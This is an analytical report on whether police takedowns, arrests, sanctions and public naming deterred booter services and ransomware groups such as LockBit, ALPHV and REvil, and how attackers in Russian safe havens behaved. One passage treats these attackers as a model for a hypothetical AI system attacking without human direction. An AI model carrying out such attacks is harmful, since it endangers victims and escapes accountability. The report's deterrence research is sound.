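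In November 2024 police seized a site that reviewed attack services and made two arrests in Germany. In December 2024 they seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. The attack data that Vu and colleagues analysed end in June 2023, so they do not show whether these later operations reduced attacks.

### Fake booters

Britain's National Crime Agency also set up websites that looked like real booters. People who registered received a warning instead of an attack service, and officers visited a few of them. The fake sites drew 7,001 visits in the two months around the first wave. On 30 December 2022 they drew 1,234, about a third as many as the seized and returning booters had that day. Visits largely stopped after about a week.

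The agency revealed its fake booter sites in March 2023. The sites also undermined trust, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers, because customers who suspect that the police run the next booter may not sign up. Nobody has isolated their effect on attacks. On HackForums, a few users warned others about traps, and the claim that booters are legal had become much rarer than in 2018. Vu and colleagues regard this as a real change in attitude, though the evidence is a small number of posts.

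### Frightened customers and lost equipment

Fear and lost equipment probably both contributed to these results. Fear is easiest to see among customers, whom police could often identify. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. This makes a warning credible to customers such as teenagers who attack from their parents' internet connection.

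*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) provides some evidence that legal reach matters more widely. It uses data on denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008 to compare countries before and after they enforced the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that commits members to outlaw such attacks and help with one another's investigations. Enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but not in countries that had made a reservation about international cooperation. This is consistent with attackers responding to the chance that foreign police will reach them. However, governments that enforce the treaty may improve security at the same time, which could also explain the reduction, and the attacks predate the booters that the Cambridge group studied.

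Police action also deterred some operators. A man who had managed servers for a booter told the researchers that he quit because of the FBI's 2018 takedowns, since the work was too tedious to justify the risk. Another operator left the business after American authorities emailed him a warning. After the December 2022 wave, 23 booters never returned, but only two of their operators said they were giving up. The rest may have been afraid, bored or short of money.

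Losing equipment could put many booters out of action at once. About fifty were active at any time in the late 2010s, but most of the smaller ones resold capacity from a few large suppliers. After the first wave in 2022, automated orders to the seized booters fell by about 80% within a week. One customer, possibly a reseller, was still sending commands for three-hour attacks months later, apparently unaware that they had no effect. Attacks on Russian targets provide weak evidence that lost equipment mattered. The 2019 estimates show these attacks falling by 33% after the FBI's operation, although the FBI could not easily arrest anyone in Russia, but the text of the same paper describes Russia as unaffected.

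Payment companies could restrict booters' income as they had restricted spammers'. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and Karami, Park and McCoy concluded in *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) that blocking convenient payments could shrink the business. Only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, though vDOS probably remained profitable until the arrests. The domain seizures relied on companies within American jurisdiction. American firms had registered 88% of the domain names that police seized in December 2022 but only 69% of those seized the following May, so some booters may have been moving outside that jurisdiction.

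Half the booters that returned were online within a day or two, so the lost equipment was quick to replace. The number of attacks took weeks to recover, probably because customers had lost their accounts and had to find a seller they trusted. An attacker who ran his own equipment and had no customers would not face that delay.

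## Did arrests, seizures and sanctions weaken ransomware groups?

Ransomware affiliates can earn far more from one attack than a booter earns from hundreds of customers, and many of them live in safe havens. The threat of arrest should therefore deter them less than it deters the booters' teenage customers. Police have nevertheless shut down several ransomware groups and badly damaged the largest, LockBit. In the main study of the subject, groups stopped operating after seven of the 17 actions taken while they were still active. The study's dates suggest that police had made arrests in every clear case. There is much less evidence that police reduced ransomware as a whole, because affiliates can move to another group when theirs collapses.

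### Seventeen actions against active groups

Much of the evidence comes from leak sites, where ransomware groups post the names of their victims. Meurs and colleagues interviewed specialists and analysed the 12,250 victims that 134 groups named on these sites between December 2019 and 4 March 2024. They also listed the actions taken against these groups: arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, seized leak sites and free decryption tools, which let victims recover their files without paying. To find these actions, they ran a Google search for every combination of group and type of action, 670 in total, and checked the results against sanctions lists, their interviews and a security company's map of ransomware groups.

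The study found 36 actions and combined related ones, leaving 29 events. It counted a group as continuing if the group listed new victims after the event, and as having stopped if it listed none and had not reopened under another name. Twelve events came too late to test, because the group had already stopped or rebranded. The table shows the other 17. The last column is inferred from the dates in the study's appendix.

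| Action | Events | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded | Groups that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Egregor |
| Sanction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Unclear |
| Frozen money | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Decryption tool | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Leak site takedown | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | DarkSide, Egregor |
| Takedown and arrest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | NetWalker, Ragnar Locker |
| Takedown and decryption tool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
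| Takedown, decryption tool and arrest | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Hive |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 7 | 2 | |

The seven stops include only four groups that clearly shut down. Egregor is counted twice, for the arrest of its affiliates on 10 February 2021 and for the takedown of its leak site six days later, although it listed its last victim on the day of the arrests. DarkSide, which attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, lost its site in May 2021, but the researchers could not tell whether police or the group itself had taken it down. They also report that DarkSide reopened as BlackMatter and then as ALPHV, so it should be counted as a rebrand. The stop credited to a sanction looks like a mistake, since all five sanctions in the study came after the group's last listed victim.

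According to the study, police made arrests and took down the leak site in the remaining four cases: Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive.

Without the duplicate and the sanction, there are 15 events. Seven included an arrest, and the group stopped after four of them. No group stopped after the eight events without an arrest; five continued and three rebranded. If arrests made no difference, the chance that all four stops would fall among the seven events with arrests is 35 in 1,365, or 2.6%. This result depends on counting the Hive operation as an event with an arrest, but the study does not identify whom police arrested. If Hive belongs with the events without arrests, the chance of a pattern at least as strong rises to 14%.

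Arrests alone were not enough. In June 2021 police arrested six people linked to the group CL0P, allegedly its money launderers. CL0P had listed 66 victims before the arrests and listed 464 more afterward. The arrest of a LockBit affiliate in June 2023 also had no visible effect. LockBit listed about 2.7 victims a day from then until February 2024, compared with about 2.5 a day before the arrest if the version of LockBit in the data started in June 2022.

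Takedowns without arrests did no better. The Trigona group carried on after Ukrainian activists, not police, took down its site in October 2023. Nine of the 13 specialists interviewed by Meurs and colleagues thought taking down a leak site was mainly symbolic. Police combined arrests with takedowns in all four successful operations, so we can't tell from those cases which mattered more. But the pattern resembles the one for booters, where arrests without a takedown had no measurable effect.

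Two of the four groups may also have come back later. Hive's operators said they had sold their software to a new group, Hunters International, which appeared nine months after the takedown. Meurs and colleagues accept this account when they count Hive as stopped, yet their list of rebrandings includes Hive. They also mention that NetWalker may have rebranded later.

### How much would have happened anyway?

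Meurs and colleagues tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero. That test is too easy to pass, because ransomware groups often close without police action. Conti, one of the largest, quarrelled publicly over its support for Russia in the war against Ukraine. Its internal chats then leaked in February 2022, and it listed its last victim four months later. The study cites Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which put the average lifespan of a type of ransomware at 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022.

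The four shutdowns came too close to the police actions to be easily explained by the groups' short lifespans. Three of the groups listed their last victim on the day police acted, and the fourth did so five days earlier. Even with an average lifespan of 70 days, a group has only about a 1.4% chance of closing on any given day. Part of the sudden stop in listings was unavoidable, because a group cannot list victims on a site that police have seized. It is more informative that the groups did not soon reappear under the same name.

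Even so, police may only have hastened the end of groups that would have shut down anyway. If a typical group in 2021 had about 153 days left, shutting it down would prevent about five months of attacks. Police may have prevented more by shutting down the groups they chose, since those hit by combined operations had run their leak sites for 622 days on average.

Police were more likely to act against groups that had more victims or attacked more large companies. It is unclear which way this biases the results. A large group may be harder to destroy because it has money to rebuild, or easier because more people can make mistakes or inform on it. The study also has no matched set of groups that police left alone.

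The study may even understate what police achieved. American agencies had reportedly hacked REvil's servers before they publicly took the group offline on 21 October 2021. REvil had listed its last victim five days earlier, so the study treats the takedown as too late to test. But the group may have shut down because it noticed the hack.

Groups that continued listed fewer victims after the event than before it in six of nine comparisons. The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143), and the periods before and after differed in length. LockBit listed 1,574 victims before the February 2024 operation and 19 after it, but the data covered only 13 days after the operation. Its daily rate fell by a little under half, from about 2.7 victims to 1.5.

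Leak sites also leave out most victims who pay, since groups use the listing as a threat or a punishment. An action that leads fewer victims to pay can therefore increase the number of listings. After a free decryption tool for the Avaddon ransomware appeared in January 2021, the group listed 173 victims in five months, compared with 23 before. Some victims may have refused to pay because they could recover their files, but Avaddon may also have changed its software and grown.

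Meurs continued this work in a doctorate for which he spent four years with Dutch police cyber teams. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PhD student* reports that police action disrupted about half of the groups it targeted. In the 2024 study, seven of 17 groups stopped (41%) and two more rebranded, which brings the total to 53%, so "about half" probably includes groups that reopened under a new name. If the headline is based on the same 29 events, it also gives the Dutch police too much credit, since they took part in six and American agencies took part in 20.

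The article reports that small businesses rarely appear on leak sites, partly because attackers prefer to advertise large victims. Police can sometimes help such businesses without arresting anyone. In one Dutch case, investigators recovered about 200 decryption keys from a ransomware group but could give them only to victims who had reported the crime.

A later analysis tries to deal with the selection problem. Meurs (2025), in *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups*, a talk at Cambridge, followed the leak sites of 176 groups until March 2025. He first estimated how likely each group was to attract police action or suffer an internal dispute. He then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much an event changes the risk that a site closes at a given moment, among sites that have survived until then:

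risk at time t = baseline risk at time t × e^(β × event)

If β were 0.7, for example, police action would roughly double the risk of closure. Meurs found that police action and internal disputes each shortened the life of a leak site, and that the two together had the strongest effect. The talk's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and Meurs was working for the Dutch police by then. Still, comparing each group with others that had survived as long is a better test than comparing the share of stops with zero.

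### Sanctions that came too late

Governments imposed the five sanctions in the 2024 study between 23 days and more than two years after the target listed its last victim. On 9 February 2023, for instance, Britain and the United States sanctioned seven members of Conti/TrickBot, which had attacked at least 149 British people and businesses (MacColl 2025, *UK's Ransomware Sanctions*). Conti had listed its last victim in June 2022. By the time of the sanctions, according to Meurs and colleagues, it had split into several new groups, including Black Basta, Akira and Royal.

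Late sanctions might still hinder people who have moved to another group, but this effect would not appear in data organised by group name. The British government also uses sanctions to expose criminals' identities, which may make others reluctant to work with them. But a victim may break the law by paying a sanctioned person, which gives a group a reason to hide its identity, as the Russian gang Evil Corp did. One specialist whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed thought sanctions made rebranding after a takedown more likely.

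### Operation Cronos against LockBit

LockBit is a better test because the authorities combined seizures, arrests, sanctions and public naming while the group was still active. The UK government attributed 25% of the world's ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. American prosecutors said it had carried out more than 2,500 attacks and taken over $500 million in ransoms, according to The Stack's *LockBit leader revealed*.

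On 19 February 2024, police replaced LockBit's leak site with their own notice. The next day, the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* announced that British investigators had infiltrated the group's network and taken control of its services. Ten countries took part in the operation, Cronos, which disrupted 34 servers in eight countries, according to the Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world's most harmful ransomware criminals*. It led to two arrests, according to the World Economic Forum's *LockBit* (2024). The United States also sanctioned two Russians as LockBit affiliates, one of whom led a subgroup, according to OCCRP's *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group*.

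The police then attacked LockBit's reputation. They kept control of its leak site and used it to announce the arrests, sanctions and seizure of cryptocurrency. According to Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos aftermath*, they also cast doubt on the group's promise to delete stolen data once a victim had paid.

The head of the National Crime Agency declared LockBit "effectively redundant", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *International operation smashes world's most harmful cyber crime group* (2024), but the group was back online four days later. Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) checked its leak site every six hours from June 2023 to December 2024 for *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, recording 1,856 victims. They found the new site on 24 February 2024, with seven copies at different addresses instead of nine. The server that held the stolen files had never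 gone offline.

In May 2024 the authorities identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. According to GBHackers (2024), he had been so confident of staying anonymous that he had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Britain froze his assets and banned him from travelling, and the United States charged him. The police put a wanted poster on his old website, offering a $10 million reward. None of this put him in custody, but it showed affiliates and victims that the police could identify even the person LockBit had tried hardest to hide.

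The police also published figures to show that joining LockBit was a poor investment. According to Computing's *LockBit leader unmasked*, nearly 60% of the 194 affiliates never received a ransom, and some of the decryption keys that victims had bought did not work. The 60% figure makes LockBit look less profitable than it was for active affiliates, because it includes 75 people who never negotiated with a victim. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* shows that 119 affiliates did negotiate, of whom 39 (33%) appear to have received nothing.

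The same announcement reports that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73% after February and that less skilled affiliates carried out the remaining attacks. The number of active affiliates fell from 194 to 69, according to GBHackers. These are the police's own figures for an operation they wanted to present as a success. The 73% also covers only LockBit, so it would include attacks that stopped because an affiliate had switched to another group's software, even if he were still attacking British companies.

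Independent monitoring by Pa Pa and colleagues supports the claim that LockBit declined, though more slowly than the police suggested. On 10 May 2024, days after police named Khoroshev, they recorded a surge in victim listings. Many of these victims had been listed before, consistent with the National Crime Agency's complaint that LockBit was republishing old names to look busier. New listings levelled off after an arrest in August, then dropped sharply after police arrested four more people on 1 October and kept falling until monitoring ended ten weeks later.

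Pa Pa and colleagues conclude that arrests and public naming may be needed to make a takedown last. Their data fit this view but do not prove it. By October, LockBit had spent more than seven months with a damaged reputation and far fewer affiliates, so part of the decline could have been a delayed effect of the February operation. Ten weeks is also a short time in which to judge whether the decline is permanent. Changes to the group's websites were mixed. Copies of its leak site rose from seven to 20 in August, then fell back to seven in October, while copies of its private site for negotiating with victims rose from seven to 27.

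### Did victims stop believing LockBit?

Pa Pa and colleagues also looked for changes in victims' behaviour. LockBit lists a victim with a countdown and publishes the stolen data when the countdown ends. Of 981 victims seen at the countdown stage, 128 disappeared from the list before the deadline. The February operation probably accounts for 45 of these, which disappeared immediately after it. The researchers treat the other 83 as victims who may have paid, although LockBit may have removed some for other reasons.

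Before the operation, many of these removals came more than ten days ahead of the deadline. Afterwards, nearly all came in the last five days. Pa Pa and colleagues suggest that victims took the threat less seriously and waited to see what would happen. This is plausible because anyone who had seen the police running LockBit's website had reason to doubt that the group could keep its promises or carry out its threats.

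However, the statistical test of this change must have included more than the 83 removals. The Mann–Whitney test compares every removal before the operation with every removal after it. With 83 removals, there are at most 41 × 42 = 1,722 such pairs, and the test statistic cannot exceed the number of pairs, but the reported statistic is 3,210.5. If the extra removals were those of the 45 victims who disappeared because of the takedown, the result would partly reflect the police operation instead of a change in how victims behaved.

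The data that LockBit had put up for sale provides clearer evidence of lost income. Before the operation, the group had listed data from 83 victims at an average price of about $905,000. It never relisted 77 of them. It relisted the other six without a price, which probably means that it gave their data away, so the operation may have made things worse for those six.

LockBit survived and released a fourth version of its software. Someone later exposed its internal database. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of that database, reports that the group had improved its tools over five years in response to defenders, and that its affiliates adopted new methods within weeks. Police could make affiliates distrust LockBit, but its developers kept their knowledge.

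### The collapse of ALPHV

ALPHV, also called BlackCat, was the third name of an operation that began as DarkSide. Its leak site went offline on 7 December 2023 for more than 30 hours. It came back without the data of earlier victims, and on 19 December an FBI banner replaced it, according to Arete's *Law enforcement actions leave ALPHV BlackCat scrambling to salvage operations*. The group briefly regained control of the site before the FBI retook it. Police from eight countries took part, and victims received a decryption tool, but Meurs and colleagues record no arrest.

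ALPHV listed 64 more victims over the next eleven weeks. In February 2024 it attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. In early March it closed in what looked like an exit scam, as *Ransomware Recruitment Efforts Following Law Enforcement Disruption* describes. In an exit scam, a group's leaders pretend that the police have shut them down so that they can keep the affiliates' share of the ransoms. Meurs and colleagues count ALPHV as a group that continued because their data end on 4 March. A few more weeks of data would probably have changed their result to eight stops and seven continuations.

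It is unclear how much the police contributed to the collapse. They may have given the leaders more reason to cheat affiliates by shortening the time the group could expect to survive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leaders earn $2 million a month as long as affiliates trust them, and that they could steal $20 million from one large ransom. If they expect to operate for another two years, they would earn more by staying honest ($48 million). If they expect to last only six months, they would earn only $12 million that way, so stealing the ransom would pay better. But an unusually large ransom could also tempt a group that had no trouble with the police.

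An exit scam also does harm after the group is gone, because affiliates of other groups learn that their own leaders might do the same. ALPHV's leaders apparently robbed their affiliates within weeks of the police showing LockBit's affiliates that their leaders could not protect them.

### Where the affiliates went

If their supplier disappears, affiliates still know how to break into a network and which data is valuable, and they can rent different software. If the police counts are right, about 125 of LockBit's 194 affiliates had stopped using it by May 2024. Some may have given up crime, and many had never earned anything, but the rest could look for a new supplier.

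Other groups gained from this. According to SC Media, the total number of victims listed after the takedowns was roughly the same but spread across more groups, new groups appeared faster than ever before, and some affiliates seem to have started working alone. Qilin, which had listed few victims since it appeared in October 2022, benefited notably. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* also reports that competitors benefited from LockBit's trouble, although it forecast that LockBit's own list of victims would shrink gradually.

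Some of this displacement may be incomplete. Moving takes time, a new group may take a larger share of the ransom or have worse software, and victims may be harder to persuade that paying an unknown group will work. Meurs expects many groups to stay small to attract less attention from the police while still attacking large companies. Smaller groups lose less when the police catch one of them, but they have less money for development and fewer people to share the work.

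Whether a police operation succeeded therefore depends on what it was meant to weaken. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues, proposes judging operations by their severity, their scope, the signal they send, how long their effects last and how easily criminals can reverse them. It also separates effects on one group from effects on ransomware as a whole. Cronos did well against LockBit on most of these measures, because the group could replace its servers in days but not its reputation. If other groups then listed as many victims as LockBit had lost, the operation's effect on ransomware as a whole must have been much smaller.

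### Why payments and victim counts can disagree

Ransom payments give a different picture from leak sites. Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, a fall of 35%. It adds up the payments received by cryptocurrency wallets it has linked to criminals, so its totals tend to rise as it identifies more wallets. Its first estimate for 2023 was $1.1 billion. If the 2024 figure rose by the same proportion, it would reach about $925 million and the fall would shrink to 26%.

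Payments can fall while the number of listed victims stays the same or rises, because leak sites mostly show people who have not paid. Let N be the number of attacks, s the share of victims who pay and a the average payment. If groups list every victim who refuses:

payments = N × s × a

listed victims = N × (1 − s)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 attacks in a year, half the victims pay, and the average payment is $1 million. Criminals receive $500 million and list the 500 victims who did not pay. The next year there are 800 attacks, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is unchanged. Criminals receive $240 million and list 560 victims. Anyone who counted only the listings would conclude that ransomware had grown by 12%, although attacks had fallen by 20%.

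Listings could also fall while criminals earned more, if victims became more willing to pay. Groups can also raise their counts by inventing victims, republishing old ones as LockBit did, or attacking many small companies that could never pay much. Neither series directly counts attacks, and the share of victims who pay is poorly known. Meurs told Computer Weekly that only about five in 100 organisations could recover from their backups and that the others paid. If that were true everywhere, the 12,250 listed victims in his 2024 study would imply about 245,000 attacks in four years, which suggests that his figure describes a particular set of Dutch cases.

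The fall in payments in 2024 fits the idea that police damaged the trust that ransom payments depend on. It came in the year of Cronos, ALPHV's exit scam and the first phase of Operation Endgame, which hit malware that gave ransomware groups access to their victims. Police had also obtained more than 2,500 working LockBit decryption keys, which gave some victims an alternative to paying. But better backups, stricter insurers and more legal advice against paying would also reduce payments, and none of these requires arresting or identifying an attacker. A single yearly total cannot show how much each cause contributed.

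## How do human attackers behave when no police force can reach them?

LockBit's alleged leader remained free after being named because he was in Russia. The same is true of many others whom American and European prosecutors have charged with cybercrime. These people are the nearest historical comparison for an AI system that attacks without human direction, which police could not lock up either. They kept stealing for years after the charges, but most ransomware groups avoided victims in Russia and its neighbours, and a few groups retreated briefly when an attack angered a powerful government. Some technical defences also worked against them without arrests.

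### How close is the comparison?

People in a safe haven are hard to arrest, but many of them eventually travel. Police arrested Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who sold ransomware groups access to company networks, in Rome in January 2024, and an American court later sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian living in Moscow, travelled to Georgia, where police arrested him in December 2023. He received 102 months, according to Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026).

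Russia sometimes recovers cybercriminals who are arrested abroad, however. It got two convicted hackers back in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, and in February 2025 it recovered Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes these cases in a study of Russian cybercriminals by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about such threats. In Becker's model, the prospect of an exchange lowers the punishment a criminal expects from a conviction. But one of the two hackers was the son of a member of parliament and the other's company had Kremlin contracts, so an ordinary affiliate could not count on the same treatment.

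Russian hackers are beyond the FBI's reach, but Russian police can arrest them and take their money at any time. Much of the restraint these hackers showed seems to come from that risk. The comparison with an attacker that has no body, home or savings is weakest here, because such an attacker would not face that risk in the same way.

### Russia's bargain with ransomware groups

Russia does not extradite its own citizens. *Ransomware Enforcement Operations in 2020 and 2021* (Vögele 2022) reports that American requests for Russia's help extraditing ransomware groups long produced no results, even after the two countries held a summit in June 2021. Because they were safe from extradition, some groups could operate like ordinary companies. Zolotarjovs's group, which had links to former members of Conti, worked for a time from an office in St Petersburg. Prosecutors said many of its members were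 former Russian police officers, who used their connections to search government databases and intimidate critics.

In return, the groups were expected not to attack victims in their home countries. On 4 May 2021, the people behind the Ransom Cartel ransomware advertised on a Russian-language forum for access to company networks anywhere outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet countries. The advertisement appears in an American indictment, according to The Hacker News' *Ransom Cartel Creator Gets 16 Years in Prison for Operating Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026).

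Many groups build this rule into their software. In May 2021 KrebsOnSecurity pointed out that virtually all ransomware refuses to install itself on a Windows computer that has certain keyboard layouts, such as Russian or Ukrainian. Anyone can add such a layout in the computer's settings as an almost free defence. But it works only while attackers fear their local police, because a programmer could delete the check in minutes.

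The same people, with the same skills and software, attacked where the police could not punish them and held back where the police could, which is some of the better evidence that the threat of arrest restrains cybercriminals. But attackers may also spare Russian companies because those companies pay smaller ransoms, or out of patriotism. Since May 2024, according to Recorded Future, ransomware operators have also forbidden attacks on the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Brazil. Many companies there could pay, so politics is the likelier reason for that rule. Nobody has counted how often affiliates obey it.

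Recorded Future argues that the Russian authorities protect criminals who are useful to their intelligence services and sacrifice others when foreign pressure grows. In September 2024, for example, American and European authorities acted against Cryptex and two other money-laundering services. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. They had probably been watching the services for some time, because such a large case takes longer than a week to prepare.

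By contrast, the company had seen no Russian action against four members of the TrickBot group whom German police had placed on the EU's most-wanted list in May 2025. One of them was Vitalii Kovalev, the group's alleged leader. In leaked chats, another criminal linked him to Russia's security service, the FSB. Criminals may exaggerate their own or their rivals' connections, and a lack of public arrests does not prove that anyone made a deal. The study treats such events as indicators, not proof.

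Even in Russia, some people see a risk of punishment. On one criminal forum, a user argued that the prospect of decades in prison made legal work more attractive, especially for beginners. Others replied that no legal job in the former Soviet countries paid as well. Both sides were weighing the factors in Becker's model, and those who stayed in crime may have had worse legal alternatives.

### The REvil arrests

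In the best-known Russian operation against ransomware, in January 2022, the FSB raided 25 addresses, detained 14 people linked to REvil and said it had acted at the request of the American authorities, according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang*. It seized 426 million roubles (about $5.6 million), $600,000, €500,000 and 20 luxury cars. The state news agency TASS reported the FSB's claim that it had identified every member of the group and that REvil no longer existed. REvil had been offline since the previous October.

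Many experts thought Moscow was trying to reduce tension over the 100,000 troops it had sent to Ukraine's border, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). Russia invaded weeks later, and the case largely disappeared from the news.

Only eight of the 14 detainees reached court, on charges of payment fraud instead of ransomware (The Record, *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud*, 2025). In October 2024, a military court in St Petersburg convicted four of them. Two received four and a half and five years (Dissent, *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court*, 2024), and the longest sentence was six and a half years. In June 2025, a court sentenced the other four to five years but released them immediately because they had already spent enough time in detention. An American court had given Yaroslav Vasinskyi 13 years and seven months for attacks with REvil's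 ransomware.

The Record reports that the four men left court only because they had already served their time. This conflicts with Recorded Future's description of the Russian outcomes as suspended sentences, which would suggest the arrests were for show. The men's punishment was real, but it depended on what Moscow wanted from Washington when the FSB arrested them.

After an arrest linked to REvil in November 2023, members of the ransomware group Black Basta protected themselves by deleting the cryptocurrency wallets and other data they had shared with the arrested man. But they continued to attack companies.

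### After the Colonial Pipeline attack

Attackers in safe havens sometimes responded to foreign governments. In May 2021, DarkSide's attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline caused a six-day outage and fuel shortages in the United States. On 14 May, DarkSide told its affiliates it was closing because of American pressure. The group said someone had seized its servers and moved its founders' and affiliates' money to an unknown account, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *DarkSide Ransomware Gang Quits After Servers, Bitcoin Stash Seized* (2021).

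The message may have been partly false. Leaders who wanted to keep their affiliates' money would have had a reason to send it, and the same operation ended in an apparent exit scam in 2024 under its third name, ALPHV. But American investigators recovered about $2.3 million of Colonial's ransom in June 2021, so the authorities could reach at least some of the money.

XSS and Exploit, the two main Russian-language forums where ransomware groups recruited affiliates, also reacted by banning ransomware advertising on 13 and 14 May, according to Flashpoint's *Where do cybercriminals stand on ransomware*. Some reports include a third forum, RaidForums, but its administrator said his announcement of a ban was a joke, according to ReliaQuest's *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban*.

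The XSS administrator gave "too much PR" as a reason for the ban, according to *Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads*. Publicity is a problem for a criminal forum mainly because it attracts the authorities, so fear of governments is a plausible motive. But the forum gave up little, since the administrator had found only a few discussions to delete.

The forums did not strictly enforce their bans on ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine reported that researchers at the security firm Digital Shadows thought ransomware groups were probably still using the forums under other names and in coded language. In July 2021, a rival forum called RAMP relaunched and let ransomware groups recruit openly. LockBit, Conti and ALPHV all joined, according to ReliaQuest. Rapid7's *Selling Ransomware Breaches* (2024) reports that RAMP had over 14,000 members by 2024 and admitted only people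 who had been active for at least two months on XSS and Exploit, which had both banned ransomware.

The bans may still have hindered new groups, which had no established name to attract affiliates, but they did not stop the large ones. REvil attacked the meat company JBS about two weeks later, and in July its attack on the software supplier Kaseya spread ransomware to companies around the world.

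Police responded to those attacks. Vögele counted 38 police operations against ransomware groups and their helpers in 2021, compared with four in 2020, and the operations against REvil began only after the JBS attack. Attackers therefore had good reason to think that threatening a country's fuel or food would bring trouble and that attacking an ordinary company probably would not. Nobody can count the pipelines and power stations that groups left alone for this reason. The groups' visible retreat lasted only weeks. The security firm Intel 471 had warned that they would probably return under new names, and DarkSide soon did, as BlackMatter.

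### Did ransomware groups spare hospitals?

Some groups forbid attacks on hospitals. Bisson (2021) describes one group that barred its affiliates from attacking healthcare organisations, non-profits and public bodies. The newer groups Anubis and PlayBoy have similar rules, which Recorded Future interprets as ways to avoid attention and stay within what the Russian authorities tolerate.

Money may explain some of these rules better than fear or conscience. In January 2025, a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 exempted hospitals, but not private plastic surgery and dental clinics. It also exempted companies with annual revenue below $4 million, and schools other than major universities. These exemptions would have left the organisations most able to pay as targets. The rules may have meant nothing, because other groups had already listed 90% of the victims it claimed.

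Other groups attacked hospitals deliberately. In 2020 the FBI and other American agencies warned that Ryuk's operators were heavily targeting hospitals, and one attack cost the hospital chain Universal Health Services $67 million, according to Greig (2026), in *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*. NetWalker's affiliates also targeted healthcare during the pandemic. On the day DarkSide announced its closure, attackers using Conti ransomware disabled computers across Ireland's public health service. Days later they provided the decryption key for free but still threatened to publish patients' data.

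When a children's healthcare provider refused to pay, Zolotarjovs went further than most attackers and told his colleagues to leak or sell the children's records to frighten future victims.

There is no reliable figure for how often groups broke their own rules, but rules against attacking hospitals gave them little protection, because an affiliate whose group forbade such attacks could rent software from another that allowed them. Being within reach of the police did not always stop attackers either. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator* that Ukrainian police arrested a Ryuk member in Kyiv, and that an American court sentenced a Ukrainian to 70 months for attacks that included hospitals.

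### Sanctions and indictments without arrest

Sanctions can affect an attacker whom nobody can arrest, because they also apply to the people who might pay him. In December 2019, the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian gang Evil Corp and charged its alleged leader, Maksim Yakubets. American officials accused the gang of stealing more than $100 million with Dridex, malware that steals banking passwords. Yakubets stayed in Russia, but Americans could no longer legally pay the gang's ransoms, and firms that negotiate for victims had reason to refuse such cases because American authorities could penalize them.

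Evil Corp made itself harder to recognise. It released the WastedLocker ransomware in 2020 and later introduced several others, including Hades and Macaw. By 2022, hackers linked to the gang were using LockBit's software, which many unrelated affiliates also used. Victims could no longer tell from the software whether they were paying a sanctioned gang.

Evil Corp's name changes probably cost it money, although nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. The gang had to earn victims' trust again under each new name, but after the sanctions, using its own name made it harder to get paid. These sanctions had a greater effect than the late sanctions that Meurs and colleagues studied.

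Companies that rent servers to criminals have adapted similarly. In May 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on the owners of Stark Industries, a hosting company linked to Russian cyberattacks. The company changed its name and moved its assets to related firms, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Another host, Aeza, moved some of its equipment to companies in Serbia and Britain after American sanctions in July 2025.

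Arrests inside Russia seem to have hurt Aeza more. In April 2025, Russian police detained its chief executive and a co-founder over their alleged role in hosting an online drug market. Customers complained of outages and suspended payments, and competitors began offering to host them. Aeza had also hosted a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, so being useful to the state did not fully protect it once the case involved drugs sold in Russia.

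Publicly naming suspects did little to hurt their standing among other criminals. Recorded Future found that several people named in Operation Endgame, including a man charged over the DanaBot malware, had kept their accounts on criminal forums.

North Korea's hackers are the extreme case because they work for the state that shelters them. The United States charged one of them in 2018 over the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and the release of WannaCry, a ransomware worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. It charged two more in 2021, and none of the three is in American custody. Their government has no interest in arresting them, and they may not be free to stop.

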